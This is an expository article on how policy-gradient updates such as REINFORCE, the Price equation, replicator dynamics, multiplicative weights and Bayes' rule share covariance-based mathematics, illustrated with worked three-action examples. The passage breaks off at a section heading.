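# Policy gradients, replicator dynamics and the Price equation: what the mathematics of learning shares with natural selection

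## What are policies, populations and fitness?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that better-rewarded actions become more probable. Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more descendants become a larger share of a population. The two act on different material and at very different speeds, but they share some mathematics. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, change a program in proportion to the covariance between the reward and a property of the action taken. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the Price equation, a general formula of evolutionary biology, selection is expressed as the covariance between fitness and a trait. Three other rules share a different form: the replicator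 equation, which describes how the shares of competing types change; the multiplicative-weights algorithm, for learning which option performs best; and Bayes' rule, for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

The biological formulas came before the machine-learning methods. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, expressed the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next as a covariance. Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 had each found that relation independently, according to Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*. Price added a second term that makes the equation exact. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, wrote down the rule that later authors named the replicator equation. In machine learning, Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist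 Reinforcement Learning*, named a class of policy-gradient methods REINFORCE. Variants of these methods now train language models.

Price intended his formula to apply beyond genes. His 1970 paper applies it to students on a course. If the chance of finishing varies with IQ, and IQ does not change during the course, the same covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enrol and those who finish. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), an essay written in about 1971 and published after his death, describes trial-and-error learning as simply learning by selection.

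The similarity between learning and natural selection matters outside mathematics because people use each to draw conclusions about the other. Some writers on AI risk treat human evolution as a guide to what training by reward will produce, and some biologists describe evolution as a kind of learning. A shared equation seems to justify both. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, claims that natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the algorithms that train neural networks are special cases of one law, but grants that the law is, at the outset, only a way of dividing change into parts. How far such a law supports these arguments depends on what its terms stand for in each field, so those terms need defining first.

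### Policies, rewards and advantages

A policy is a probability distribution over actions. In Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy is the language model being trained. It receives a prompt and generates a completion, and a second model, the reward model, scores it. Many implementations treat the whole completion as a single action, so the policy assigns a probability to every possible completion of a given prompt.

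The number of possible responses to a real prompt is too large to write out, so suppose that a model can give only three, A, B and C. It gives A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The average reward weights each reward by the probability of the action that earns it:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4

The advantage of an action is its reward minus this average.

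| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 |

The advantages, weighted by their probabilities, always sum to zero. In this example, the weighted values are −0.28, 0.12 and 0.16. Unlike a reward, an advantage depends on the current policy. B earns half as much as C, but its advantage is positive because a model that mostly answers A earns less than B on average. If the model came to answer C with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.1, the average reward would be 1.6 and the advantage of B would be −0.6, even though B's reward would be the same.

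Training is meant to raise the average reward, which Williams called expected reinforcement. Williams listed three sources of chance: the input the learner receives, the output it produces, and the reward that follows a given input and output. The example has one prompt and fixed rewards, so only the model's choice of output is random. Williams also assumed that the environment's rules for supplying inputs and rewards stay the same over time. Without that assumption, the learner would have no single fixed quantity to maximise.

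### Parameters, the softmax and the gradient

Nobody sets the probabilities of a model directly. A model has parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and the probabilities follow from them. In the simplest arrangement there is one parameter for each action, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

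probability of a = exp(logit of a) / sum of exp(logit) over all actions

The exponentials of the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0 are about 7, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the example's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this by adding 1000 to every logit, which leaves every probability unchanged. Raising a single logit changes all the probabilities, since they must sum to one. If the logit of C goes up by 1, the probability of C rises from 0.1 to about 0.23, while A falls to about 0.60 and B to about 0.17. A and B lose in proportion to what they had, so A remains three and a half times as probable as B. Types in a biological population likewise compete for a fixed total, since one type's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

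The gradient of the average reward is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the average reward changes when only that parameter moves slightly. In the example, adding 0.01 to the logit of C raises the average reward from 0.4 to about 0.4016, a rate of 0.16. The same increase to the logit of B gives a rate of 0.12, and to the logit of A a rate of −0.28. The gradient is therefore (−0.28, 0.12, 0.16). Its entries sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the average reward.

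A gradient step adds to each parameter its entry in the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers the logit of A by 0.28 and raises those of B and C by 0.12 and 0.16. The probabilities become about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, and the average reward rises to about 0.53. The gradient gives the best direction for a small move, but a large enough step in that direction can overshoot.

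A language model has no separate parameter for each response. It builds a response out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the same large set of parameters to compute the logits for each next token, so training usually can't make one response more probable without altering others, including responses to other prompts. A program also can't go through every possible response to find the exact gradient, so it samples some responses, scores them and estimates the gradient from those. Williams proved that if all parameters share one learning rate, the steps of REINFORCE, averaged over the random choices, point along the gradient of the average reward, though a single step may point in another direction.

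### Types, shares and fitness

In biology, the counterparts of actions are types, the competing variants in a population. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) allows a type to be a version of a gene, a whole genetic make-up, an observable characteristic or a group of individuals. Each type's share of the population is a number between zero and one, and the shares add up to one. A list of shares is therefore the same kind of mathematical object as a policy.

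*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines the fitness of a type as its later share of the population divided by its earlier share. We call this relative fitness to distinguish it from other uses of the word. A type's later share is the fraction of the new population that descends from it, whatever the descendants are like. A type that goes from 0.2 of the population to 0.3 has a relative fitness of 1.5. The average relative fitness, weighted by the earlier shares, is always one because the later shares add up to one. If a parent of type A has a mutant offspring that looks like C, the offspring counts towards A's share. The transmission term of the Price equation accounts separately for the change in the offspring's characteristics.

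Now let A, B and C be types with shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let the rewards 0, 1 and 2 be their fitnesses. The mean fitness is 0.4, and the column of advantages gives each type's fitness minus the mean. How the shares change depends on what a fitness of 2 means, and there are two common interpretations.

Suppose first that fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and that parents die after breeding. In a population of 100, the 70 individuals of type A leave none, the 20 of type B leave one each and the 10 of type C leave two each. The next generation has 40 members, half B and half C, and type A is extinct. Mean fitness is 0.4. Relative fitness is fitness divided by this mean, so it is 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 5 for C.

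Taylor and Jonker used fitness as a growth rate instead. In a short time, each individual adds new individuals in proportion to its fitness and the time elapsed, and it does not have to die. Over a tenth of a unit of time, the 70 of type A stay at 70, the 20 of type B become 22 and the 10 of type C become 12. The total is now 104, so type A's share falls even though it loses no members. The shares are about 0.67, 0.21 and 0.12, and the relative fitnesses are 0.96, 1.06 and 1.15. For very short times, the proportional change in each share depends only on the difference between the type's fitness and the mean, which is the same quantity as the advantage. This relationship is the replicator equation.

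The choice of fitness measure affects any comparison with rewards. Offspring counts have a natural zero and cannot be negative, but rewards have neither property. Adding 10 to every reward in the example leaves all three advantages, and therefore the gradient, unchanged. If the rewards are offspring counts, however, the same addition changes the relative fitnesses from 0, 2.5 and 5 to 0.96, 1.06 and 1.15, so the least fit type declines slightly instead of going extinct in one step. Equating reward with fitness therefore does not determine how a population changes unless one also specifies the kind of fitness and the length of the step.

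### Traits and covariance

A trait is any number that one can measure on a type. Gardner's examples are the size of an animal's antlers and a disposition towards altruism. A trait need not affect fitness. Price imagined a prospector who selects ore samples by their visible gold. If silver tends to occur in the same rock, the selected samples will also hold more silver than the rest, though the prospector never noticed it.

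Covariance expresses that kind of association as a number. For each type one takes the amount by which the first quantity differs from its mean, multiplies it by the amount by which the second differs from its own mean, and averages the products with the shares as weights. With E for such an average, there are two equivalent formulas:

Cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x]) × (y − E[y])] = E[xy] − E[x] × E[y]

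The covariance of two quantities is positive if high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, negative if they tend to go with low values, and zero if the two have no linear relationship.

Take the three responses again and let the trait be their length: 10 words for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. The mean length is 7 + 6 + 2 = 15 words, so the lengths differ from the mean by −5, 15 and 5. The rewards differ from theirs by the advantages, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6. The covariance is

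0.7 × (−0.4) × (−5) + 0.2 × 0.6 × 15 + 0.1 × 1.6 × 5 = 1.4 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 4

The covariance is positive, so longer responses tend to earn more under this policy. This doesn't show that the reward depends on length. The longest response, B, doesn't earn the highest reward, and the scores may reflect accuracy alone, with length merely correlated with it. The covariance also depends on the policy's current probabilities as well as the responses, so different weights on A, B and C would change it.

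### Selection among actions and selection among models

So far, the competitors have been the possible responses of one model, but whole models can also compete. A laboratory may train several, test them and keep the best, and users may switch between released models. Two of Gardner's terms distinguish these cases. The unit of selection is the kind of thing that has a share, and the arena of selection is the full set of such things. In the three-action example, the unit is a response and the arena is one model's policy on a single prompt. When laboratories or users choose between models, the unit is a model with all its parameters and the arena is the set of candidate models. Length is a trait of a response, while a tendency to give long answers is a trait of a model.

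The same numbers can describe a policy or a population, which makes the two easy to confuse. Taylor and Jonker observed that a list such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 may stand for the shares of a population in which each player always uses one strategy, or for how often each strategy is used overall by players who mix them, and that their mathematics does not distinguish between these. For example, one model that answers A seven times in ten, B twice and C once has the same list as ten models of which seven always answer A, two always answer B and one always answers C. After a round of selection the two lists may still match, but the single model has new parameters and still gives all three answers. In the population, no individual model has changed. There are fewer models that answer A and more that give the other answers, and each still gives only one answer.

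Frank connects the two by a mathematical limit. He starts with many settings of the parameters, each with its own share, and follows their mean. As the settings converge on the mean, the formula becomes an update of a single setting. The covariances among settings shrink towards zero, and other measures of the curvature of parameter space replace them. An ordinary training run starts at that limit, with one setting of the parameters at a time. Saying that training selects for long answers can therefore mean that longer responses became more probable within one model, or that models that tend to give long answers displaced others. The second meaning requires a population of models, which an ordinary run does not contain.

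## Why is a REINFORCE update a covariance, as selection is in the Price equation?

REINFORCE moves a policy's parameters by the average of reward times score function, where the score function of an action is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. This average is a covariance because the score function has a mean of zero. The selection term of the Price equation is a covariance because relative fitness has a mean of one. The two covariances describe changes in different quantities, a policy's parameters in REINFORCE and a population's average trait in the Price equation.

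### From average reward to a covariance

Let π(a) be the probability of action a, R(a) its reward and J the average reward. The symbol Σ is a sum over all actions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

Moving the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward of any given action, so

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

This sum is not yet an average over the policy's actions, because its terms carry no probability weights. The score function, s(a) = ∇ log π(a), supplies them. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, s(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). Hence ∇π(a) = π(a) s(a), and

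∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) s(a) = E[R s]

A program can estimate this average by sampling actions. The same substitution gives the mean of the score function:

E[s] = Σ π(a) s(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient. Since a covariance is E[R s] − E[R] × E[s], and the second part is zero,

∇J = E[R s] = Cov(R, s)

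The identity requires that the reward for a given action not depend on the parameters, and that every action have a positive probability, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. The actions must also come from the current policy. If an older version produced them, the current score function no longer averages to zero over the sample, and the program has to reweight the actions first.

For a softmax policy with one logit per action, the score function has a simple form. Its entry for a given logit is one minus the action's probability if the policy took that action, and minus the probability if it took another. The three-action example from the previous section gives these values:

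| Action taken | Probability | Reward | Score, logit of A | Score, logit of B | Score, logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

The scores in each column have a probability-weighted average of zero, so their covariance with reward is the sum, over the rows, of probability times score times reward. Action A adds nothing to the sum because its reward is zero.

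Logit of A: 0.2 × 1 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 2 × (−0.7) = −0.28

Logit of B: 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 × (−0.2) = 0.12

Logit of C: 0.2 × 1 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.16

The result, (−0.28, 0.12, 0.16), is the gradient that the previous section found by raising each logit slightly. Each entry is also the action's probability times its advantage, so the entry for A is 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28.

The same theory applies to a language model. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the score of the response is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

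### Why a baseline changes nothing on average

Many training programs subtract a number, the baseline, from every reward before they compute the update. For a baseline b,

E[(R − b) s] = E[R s] − b × E[s] = E[R s]

The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled action, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. If the baseline is the average reward, the update becomes the average of advantage times score, which is the covariance of reward and score.

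Single steps do depend on the baseline. Suppose we add 10 to every reward in the example, so that A earns 10, B earns 11 and C earns 12. If the policy takes A, the step without a baseline is 10 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), or (3, −2, −1), a large move towards the worst action. With the average reward of 10.4 as the baseline, the step is −0.4 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), or (−0.12, 0.08, 0.04), a small move away from A. Averaged over all three actions, weighted by their probabilities, both versions give (−0.28, 0.12, 0.16). The baseline therefore affects how many samples a program needs to estimate this average reliably, but does not change the average.

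In practice, the true average reward is unknown, so a program may use the average reward of the n responses it has just sampled as the baseline. Each response then contributes to its own baseline, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of (n − 1)/n but leaves its direction unchanged. With eight responses, the expected update is seven eighths of its full size. Statisticians correct for the same factor when they estimate a covariance from a sample.

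### The Price equation from the change in a mean

The Price equation starts from a population of types. Each type has a share q, a relative fitness w and a trait value z. After one step its share is w × q, by the definition of relative fitness. Its trait value may also change, and Δz stands for the difference between the average trait of its descendants and its own. The change in the population's mean trait is the new mean minus the old:

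change in mean = Σ q w (z + Δz) − Σ q z = E[w z] − E[z] + E[w Δz]

Relative fitness averages to one, so E[z] is the same as E[w] × E[z], and the first two terms form a covariance:

change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

The covariance is the selection term and the last part is the transmission term. The derivation assumes nothing about how the types reproduce or why some do better than others, which is why biologists disagree over whether the equation explains anything.

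As an example, let the three types from the previous section, with relative fitnesses of 0, 2.5 and 5, be insects 10, 30 and 20 millimetres long. Their mean length is 15 millimetres. If offspring have the same length as their parents, the transmission term is zero. The selection term is

0.2 × 2.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 × 20 − 15 = 10

The next generation is half B and half C, with a mean length of 25 millimetres, 10 more than before. If the offspring of C are instead 4 millimetres shorter than their parents, the transmission term becomes 0.1 × 5 × (−4) = −2, and the mean rises by only 8 millimetres.

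According to Queller's *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (2017), the transmission term can include mutation, changes in the environment and selection within the parental units. The covariance includes chance differences in reproduction as well as systematic ones, so this "selection" term can be non-zero even when a trait has no effect on survival or breeding.

### The two covariances side by side

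| | REINFORCE | Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Actions | Types |
| Weights in the average | Probabilities π | Shares q |
| First variable | Reward R, which can be any number | Relative fitness w, never negative and averaging to one |
| Second variable | Score s, one number per parameter, averaging to zero | Trait z, which can be any number |
| What the covariance equals | The direction in which the parameters move | The change in the mean trait due to selection |
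| Remaining term | None | Transmission, E[w Δz] |

Only the first two rows match exactly. In the Price equation, adding the covariance to the old mean gives the new mean if the trait values stay fixed. In REINFORCE, the program multiplies the covariance by a learning rate and adds the result to the parameters. The new probabilities then depend on how the policy computes them from the parameters.

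Gardner makes the difference precise. A covariance describes selection only if one of its variables is a growth factor that links an old share to a new one. A reward is not such a factor, and in general probabilities do not grow in proportion to it. With a small learning rate η, one gradient step in the three-action example multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by about

1 − 0.124η, 1 + 0.276η and 1 + 0.316η

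If the rewards were growth rates acting for a short time η, as in Taylor and Jonker's model, the factors would be

1 − 0.4η, 1 + 0.6η and 1 + 1.6η

Under selection, C gains more of the total than B: 0.16η against 0.12η. Under the gradient step B gains more, 0.055η against 0.032η, although C earns twice the reward. The reason is that the action's current probability enters the gradient step twice. The change in a logit is proportional to the action's probability, and the effect of that logit on the probability is proportional to the probability again. B starts out twice as common as C, so it has an advantage that selection would not give it. (The natural policy gradient removes this extra weighting.)

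This difference can even reverse the direction in which a trait changes. Suppose responses A, B and C are 20, 10 and 30 words long. The covariance of reward and length is 0.4, so longer responses tend to get more reward, and selection would raise the mean length. A small gradient step lowers it, at a rate of 0.236 words per unit of learning rate, because much of the probability that A loses goes to the short response B. A positive covariance between reward and a trait therefore doesn't guarantee that REINFORCE will increase the trait's mean, even when the step is small enough for the gradient to be accurate.

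The Price equation still applies to the gradient step if relative fitness is defined properly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines it as the probability of a response after the step divided by its probability before. With this ratio, or growth factor, the equation is exact for an update by any algorithm. In the example, the covariance of length with the actual growth factors is −0.236η, which equals the change in mean length. In each training step, the covariance of reward and score determines how the parameters move, and the covariance of growth factor and trait gives the resulting change in the mean trait.

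The two are linked because the policy-gradient derivation works for any fixed property of an action, not only its reward. The gradient of mean length is the covariance of length and score, which here is (0.7, −1.8, 1.1). To predict the effect of a small step on mean length, multiply this list entry by entry with the gradient of average reward, add up the products and multiply by the learning rate:

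0.7 × (−0.28) + (−1.8) × 0.12 + 1.1 × 0.16 = −0.236

The mean trait rises if the parameter changes that raise the average reward also tend to raise the trait.

Treating the score as the trait does not repair the correspondence, because the mean score stays at zero while the parameters change. If reward acts as a growth rate, the selection term is proportional to Cov(R, s), the REINFORCE covariance. But an action's score changes whenever the policy changes, so there is also a transmission term. Since the mean score is zero both before and after the step, the transmission term cancels the selection term.

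Frank's 2025 paper on learning algorithms instead treats the parameters as the trait, so the competitors are whole models rather than one model's actions. The covariance of relative fitness and parameters is then a change in the mean parameters, equal to the covariance matrix of the parameters times the slope of fitness against them.

### Where the same covariance appears in both

For one class of policies, the REINFORCE covariance has a direct meaning in the Price equation. In an exponential family, the probability of an action is

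π(a) = p(a) × exp(θ₁T₁(a) + θ₂T₂(a) + … − ψ(θ))

Here p is a fixed reference distribution, the θs are the parameters, and each T assigns a fixed number to every action. The term ψ(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. This class includes softmax policies with one logit per action, as well as the binomial and normal distributions.

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives s = T − ∇ψ. Because the score averages to zero, ∇ψ must equal E[T], so

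s = T − E[T]

Subtracting a constant from a variable does not change its covariance with another, and therefore

∇J = Cov(R, s) = Cov(R, T)

Malagò and Pistone (2014) use this formula in *Optimization via Information Geometry* to search for the highest value of a function. Unlike the score, T stays fixed when the parameters change, so it is a trait in Price's sense with no transmission term. If reward acts as a growth rate, selection changes the mean of T at the rate Cov(R, T). The vector Cov(R, T) is therefore both the velocity of the parameters under the ordinary policy gradient and the velocity of the mean of T under selection.

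In the softmax case, each T is an indicator, equal to 1 for one action and 0 for the others, so its mean is that action's probability. The numbers −0.28, 0.12 and 0.16 are therefore both the rates at which the logits change in training and the rates at which the actions' shares would change under selection. Population geneticists have long used the covariance in the second way. Queller sets the trait to 1 for one variant of a gene and 0 for the rest, and derives from the Price equation a result based on R. A. Fisher's work, that the change in the variant's frequency is its frequency times its average excess, divided by mean fitness. The average excess is the mean fitness of copies of that variant minus the mean for all variants, which is the advantage when reward replaces fitness.

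A policy with a single parameter shows how far apart the two velocities can be. Responses A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and have lengths of 10, 30 and 20 words, and the parameter tilts the policy towards longer responses. If T is the length in words, Cov(R, T) is 4, so selection would raise the mean length at 4 words per unit of time. The ordinary gradient moves the parameter at a rate of 4, and each unit of the parameter moves the mean length by the variance of T, which is 65, so the mean length rises at 260 words per unit of learning rate. If T is instead the length in tens of words, the covariance is 0.4 and the variance 0.65, and the ordinary gradient raises the mean length at only 2.6 words per unit of learning rate, a hundredth of the previous rate. The change of units does not affect selection, which would still raise the mean length at 4 words per unit of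 time.

With several parameters, the covariance matrix of the Ts replaces the variance. Since s = T − E[T], this matrix is also the Fisher information matrix. Under the ordinary gradient, the mean of T moves by this matrix times Cov(R, T), so both the direction and the speed of the change can differ from those under selection.

The two populations would differ even if their means matched. In the one-parameter policy, a small step multiplies B's probability by more than C's because B is longer, although C earns more. Selection would favour C, and that shift would take the population outside the set of distributions that the single parameter can produce. A softmax with a logit for every action avoids this problem because it can represent any list of positive probabilities.

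A language model is not an exponential family in its weights, because its logits are not linear functions of them. The identity ∇J = Cov(R, s) still holds, but the score s is not a fixed trait T minus its mean.

### How other fields arrived at the covariance

Malagò and Pistone's formula comes from work on estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which they trace to a 2011 paper with Matteucci. These algorithms search for good solutions by drawing a population of candidates from a probability distribution, selecting those with high scores, fitting a new distribution to them and drawing again. If the distribution belongs to an exponential family and is fitted by maximum likelihood, the new mean of T equals the average of T among the selected candidates. The covariance of selection and T is then the change in a population mean, as in the Price equation. Malagò and Pistone also describe a related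 algorithm that skips the fitting. It estimates the covariances of T and the function's value from a sample, multiplies them by the inverse of the covariance matrix of T, and uses the result as a gradient.

In neuroscience, the covariance appeared in an explanation of Herrnstein's matching law, which says that animals choosing repeatedly between two options often divide their choices in proportion to the reward they have obtained from each. Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proposed that the strength of a synapse changes in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity. Learning stops when that covariance is zero. Because neural activity is correlated with the choice it helps to produce, both options must then give the same average reward per choice, as the matching law requires.

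A synapse faces a difficulty that REINFORCE avoids. The score function has a mean of zero by construction, but neural activity does not, so the synapse has to subtract the mean of either the activity or the reward. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studied what happens if the subtraction is incomplete. The average change in the synapse is then proportional to

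Cov(R, N) + γ × E[R] × E[N]

where N is the neural activity and γ measures the error. In a simulation with an error of 10 per cent, the synapse grew steadily stronger even though it had been stable with exact subtraction. Once Loewenstein added a limit on the synapse's strength, small errors had little effect on choices, which came out slightly less extreme than the matching law predicts. Experiments often find the same deviation. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* also supports the theory: in that study's model of the fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain region, only covariance-based rules produced matching.

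Matching does not always maximise reward. In many of these experiments, an option the animal has neglected becomes more likely to give a reward, so reward depends on earlier choices as well as the current one. The derivation of REINFORCE for a single action assumes that reward depends only on that action. Loewenstein and Seung showed that to maximise reward in general, a synaptic learning rule must use the sum of the covariances between reward and all past neural activity. A learning rule can therefore be a covariance with reward without being the gradient of average reward.

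Two other lines of work extended the Price equation rather than rediscovering it. In 1995, Altenberg applied it to genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones and then mutating and recombining them. According to Soubki and colleagues, he defined a function that measures some property of each candidate and used the equation to track the function's average from one generation to the next. The transmission term matters here because mutation and recombination make offspring differ from their parents, whereas it is zero for a fixed property of a language model's responses.

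Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, used Price's account of selection to restate the psychological principle that animals repeat behaviour that has good consequences. Selection acts among episodes in the life of one animal, such as the trials of an experiment, and the trait is the amount of a behaviour in each episode. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* derives the formula by applying the Price equation to a single individual and replacing evolutionary fitness with a prediction from the reinforcer, such as the food obtained. The change due to selection is proportional to the behaviour's covariance with the reinforcer, multiplied by the slope of fitness against the reinforcer, and a remainder covers all other change. Because the trait is the behaviour itself, the covariance gives a change in average behaviour, as Price's does, and not a change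 in parameters.

This use of the equation needs a relation between earlier and later episodes to stand in for descent, because an animal's choices have no offspring in the ordinary sense. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) makes both membership and descent matters of degree, so an episode can count partly as a "parent" and be related to several later episodes to different extents. A softmax policy with a fixed set of actions does not need this extension, since each action before a training step corresponds to exactly one action after it.

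## Why do replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights and Bayes' rule share one equation?

The discrete replicator equation, the multiplicative-weights algorithm and Bayes' rule all revise a list of shares that add up to one. Each rule multiplies every share by a factor and then divides by the average factor, so the new shares also add up to one. In biology the factor is fitness. In multiplicative weights it depends on payoff, and in Bayes' rule it is the probability a hypothesis assigns to the evidence. The results can still differ over many steps, because fitness, unlike the probability a hypothesis assigns to the evidence, may depend on the current shares.

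### One calculation in three vocabularies

Let q(i) be the share of type i and f(i) its fitness, meaning the number of offspring per individual. The mean fitness is f̄ = Σ q(i) f(i), and the discrete replicator equation is

new q(i) = q(i) × f(i) / f̄

Multiplicative weights is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among a fixed set of options. The learner keeps a weight for each option and chooses with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round it multiplies every weight by a factor that rises with that option's payoff, R(i). In Hedge, a version by Freund and Schapire that Avramopoulos (2014), in *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*, analyses, the factor is an exponential:

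new q(i) = q(i) × exp(ηR(i)) / Σ q(j) exp(ηR(j))

Here η is the learning rate. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) uses the factor 1 + ηR(i), which is almost the same when η is small. When η is very large and payoffs are positive, the 1 becomes negligible and the rule becomes the discrete replicator equation with payoff as fitness.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H(i) after one observes evidence E:

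P(H(i) | E) = P(H(i)) × P(E | H(i)) / P(E)

P(H(i)) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. P(E | H(i)) is the likelihood, the probability that the evidence would occur if the hypothesis were true. The result is the posterior. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the average of the likelihoods weighted by the priors.

| Replicator equation | Multiplicative weights | Bayes' rule |
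|---|---|---|
| Type | Option | Hypothesis |
| Share | Weight, as a fraction of the total | Prior |
| Fitness | Payoff factor | Likelihood |
| Mean fitness | Normaliser | Probability of the evidence |
| New share | New weight, as a fraction of the total | Posterior |

In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) treated hypotheses as competing replicators with fitness proportional to likelihood, and used the analogy to find theorems about Bayesian learning. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, Harper (2010) independently found the same correspondence and set it out as a dictionary like the one above.

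The three actions A, B and C from the earlier example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If each unit of reward doubles an action's weight, their weights are multiplied by 1, 2 and 4.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Factor | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Share × factor | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Share after | 7/15 | 4/15 | 4/15 | 1 |

For the Bayesian version, suppose a machine has one of three faults, with prior probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and these faults turn on a warning light with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The overall probability that the light comes on is 0.14 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.3. If it does, the posterior probabilities of the faults are 0.14/0.3, 0.08/0.3 and 0.08/0.3, which are again 7/15, 4/15 and 4/15. The likelihoods are a fifth of the factors in the table, but only their ratios affect the result.

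The step raises the mean reward from 0.4 to 4/15 × 1 + 4/15 × 2 = 0.8. The Price equation gives the same increase. Dividing the factors by their mean of 1.5 gives relative fitnesses of 2/3, 4/3 and 8/3. The rewards of the actions do not change, so there is no transmission term, and the selection term is

Cov(w, R) = 0.2 × 4/3 × 1 + 0.1 × 8/3 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.4

If the factors are fitnesses, mean fitness also rises, from 1.5 to 31/15, or about 2.07. When the trait is fitness, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, here 0.85/1.5, or about 0.57. Variance is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower mean fitness while each type's fitness stays fixed.

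Like the Price equation, the replicator equation fits any change in the shares of existing types if we calculate relative fitness from the change itself, so we can use it to predict only if we know the fitnesses in advance. It also cannot raise the share of a type from zero, just as Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

### The continuous-time limit

When η is small, exp(ηR(i)) is approximately 1 + ηR(i), and the average factor is approximately 1 + ηR̄, where R̄ is the mean reward. Their ratio is approximately 1 + η(R(i) − R̄), so one step changes the share by about

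η × q(i) × (R(i) − R̄)

If each step lasts a time η and η shrinks to zero, the rate of change is

dq(i)/dt = q(i) × (R(i) − R̄)

This is the replicator equation in continuous time, and R(i) − R̄ is the advantage. Harper instead derives it from offspring counts, where the share of type i changes by q(i) × (f(i) − f̄)/f̄ in one generation. Dividing by f̄ affects every type equally, so it changes how fast the population moves but not its path.

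For fixed rewards the equation has an exact solution, in which the share at time t is proportional to

q(i) at the start × exp(R(i) × t)

Hedge with fixed rewards therefore follows the continuous equation exactly, even when its steps are large. Doubling is multiplication by exp(0.693), so the step with factors 1, 2 and 4 changes the shares exactly as the continuous equation would in 0.693 units of time. A second step with the same factors would give shares of about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.52, putting C ahead of B. With more steps, C's share would approach one.

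Bayesian learning from a long series of observations behaves in a similar way. Shalizi studied the case in which every hypothesis is wrong. In his example, the data consist of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come in runs of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next digit from a fixed number of earlier ones, but no fixed number is enough to give the true probabilities. A hypothesis's divergence rate measures how quickly the probability it assigns to the data falls relative to the true probability. Under suitable conditions on the prior and the data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest rate, and the posterior density of any other hypothesis shrinks exponentially at a speed equal to the gap between its rate and the lowest one. The replicator equation has the same property. Once the fittest type makes up almost the whole population, the mean fitness is almost equal to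 that type's fitness, so every other type declines at a rate almost equal to the gap between its fitness and the highest.

Mutation also has a Bayesian counterpart. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) matches it to a model in which the truth can change between observations. If a tenth of C's offspring are of type A, then after the step above C's share is 0.24 instead of 0.27, and A's is 0.49 instead of 0.47. The probabilities change in the same way if the machine's third fault has a one in ten chance of turning into the first before the next observation. Under mild conditions, old evidence gradually loses its influence in such a model. Akyıldız therefore compares evolution to an algorithm that tracks a moving target rather than one that learns from its entire past.

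### What the new shares maximise

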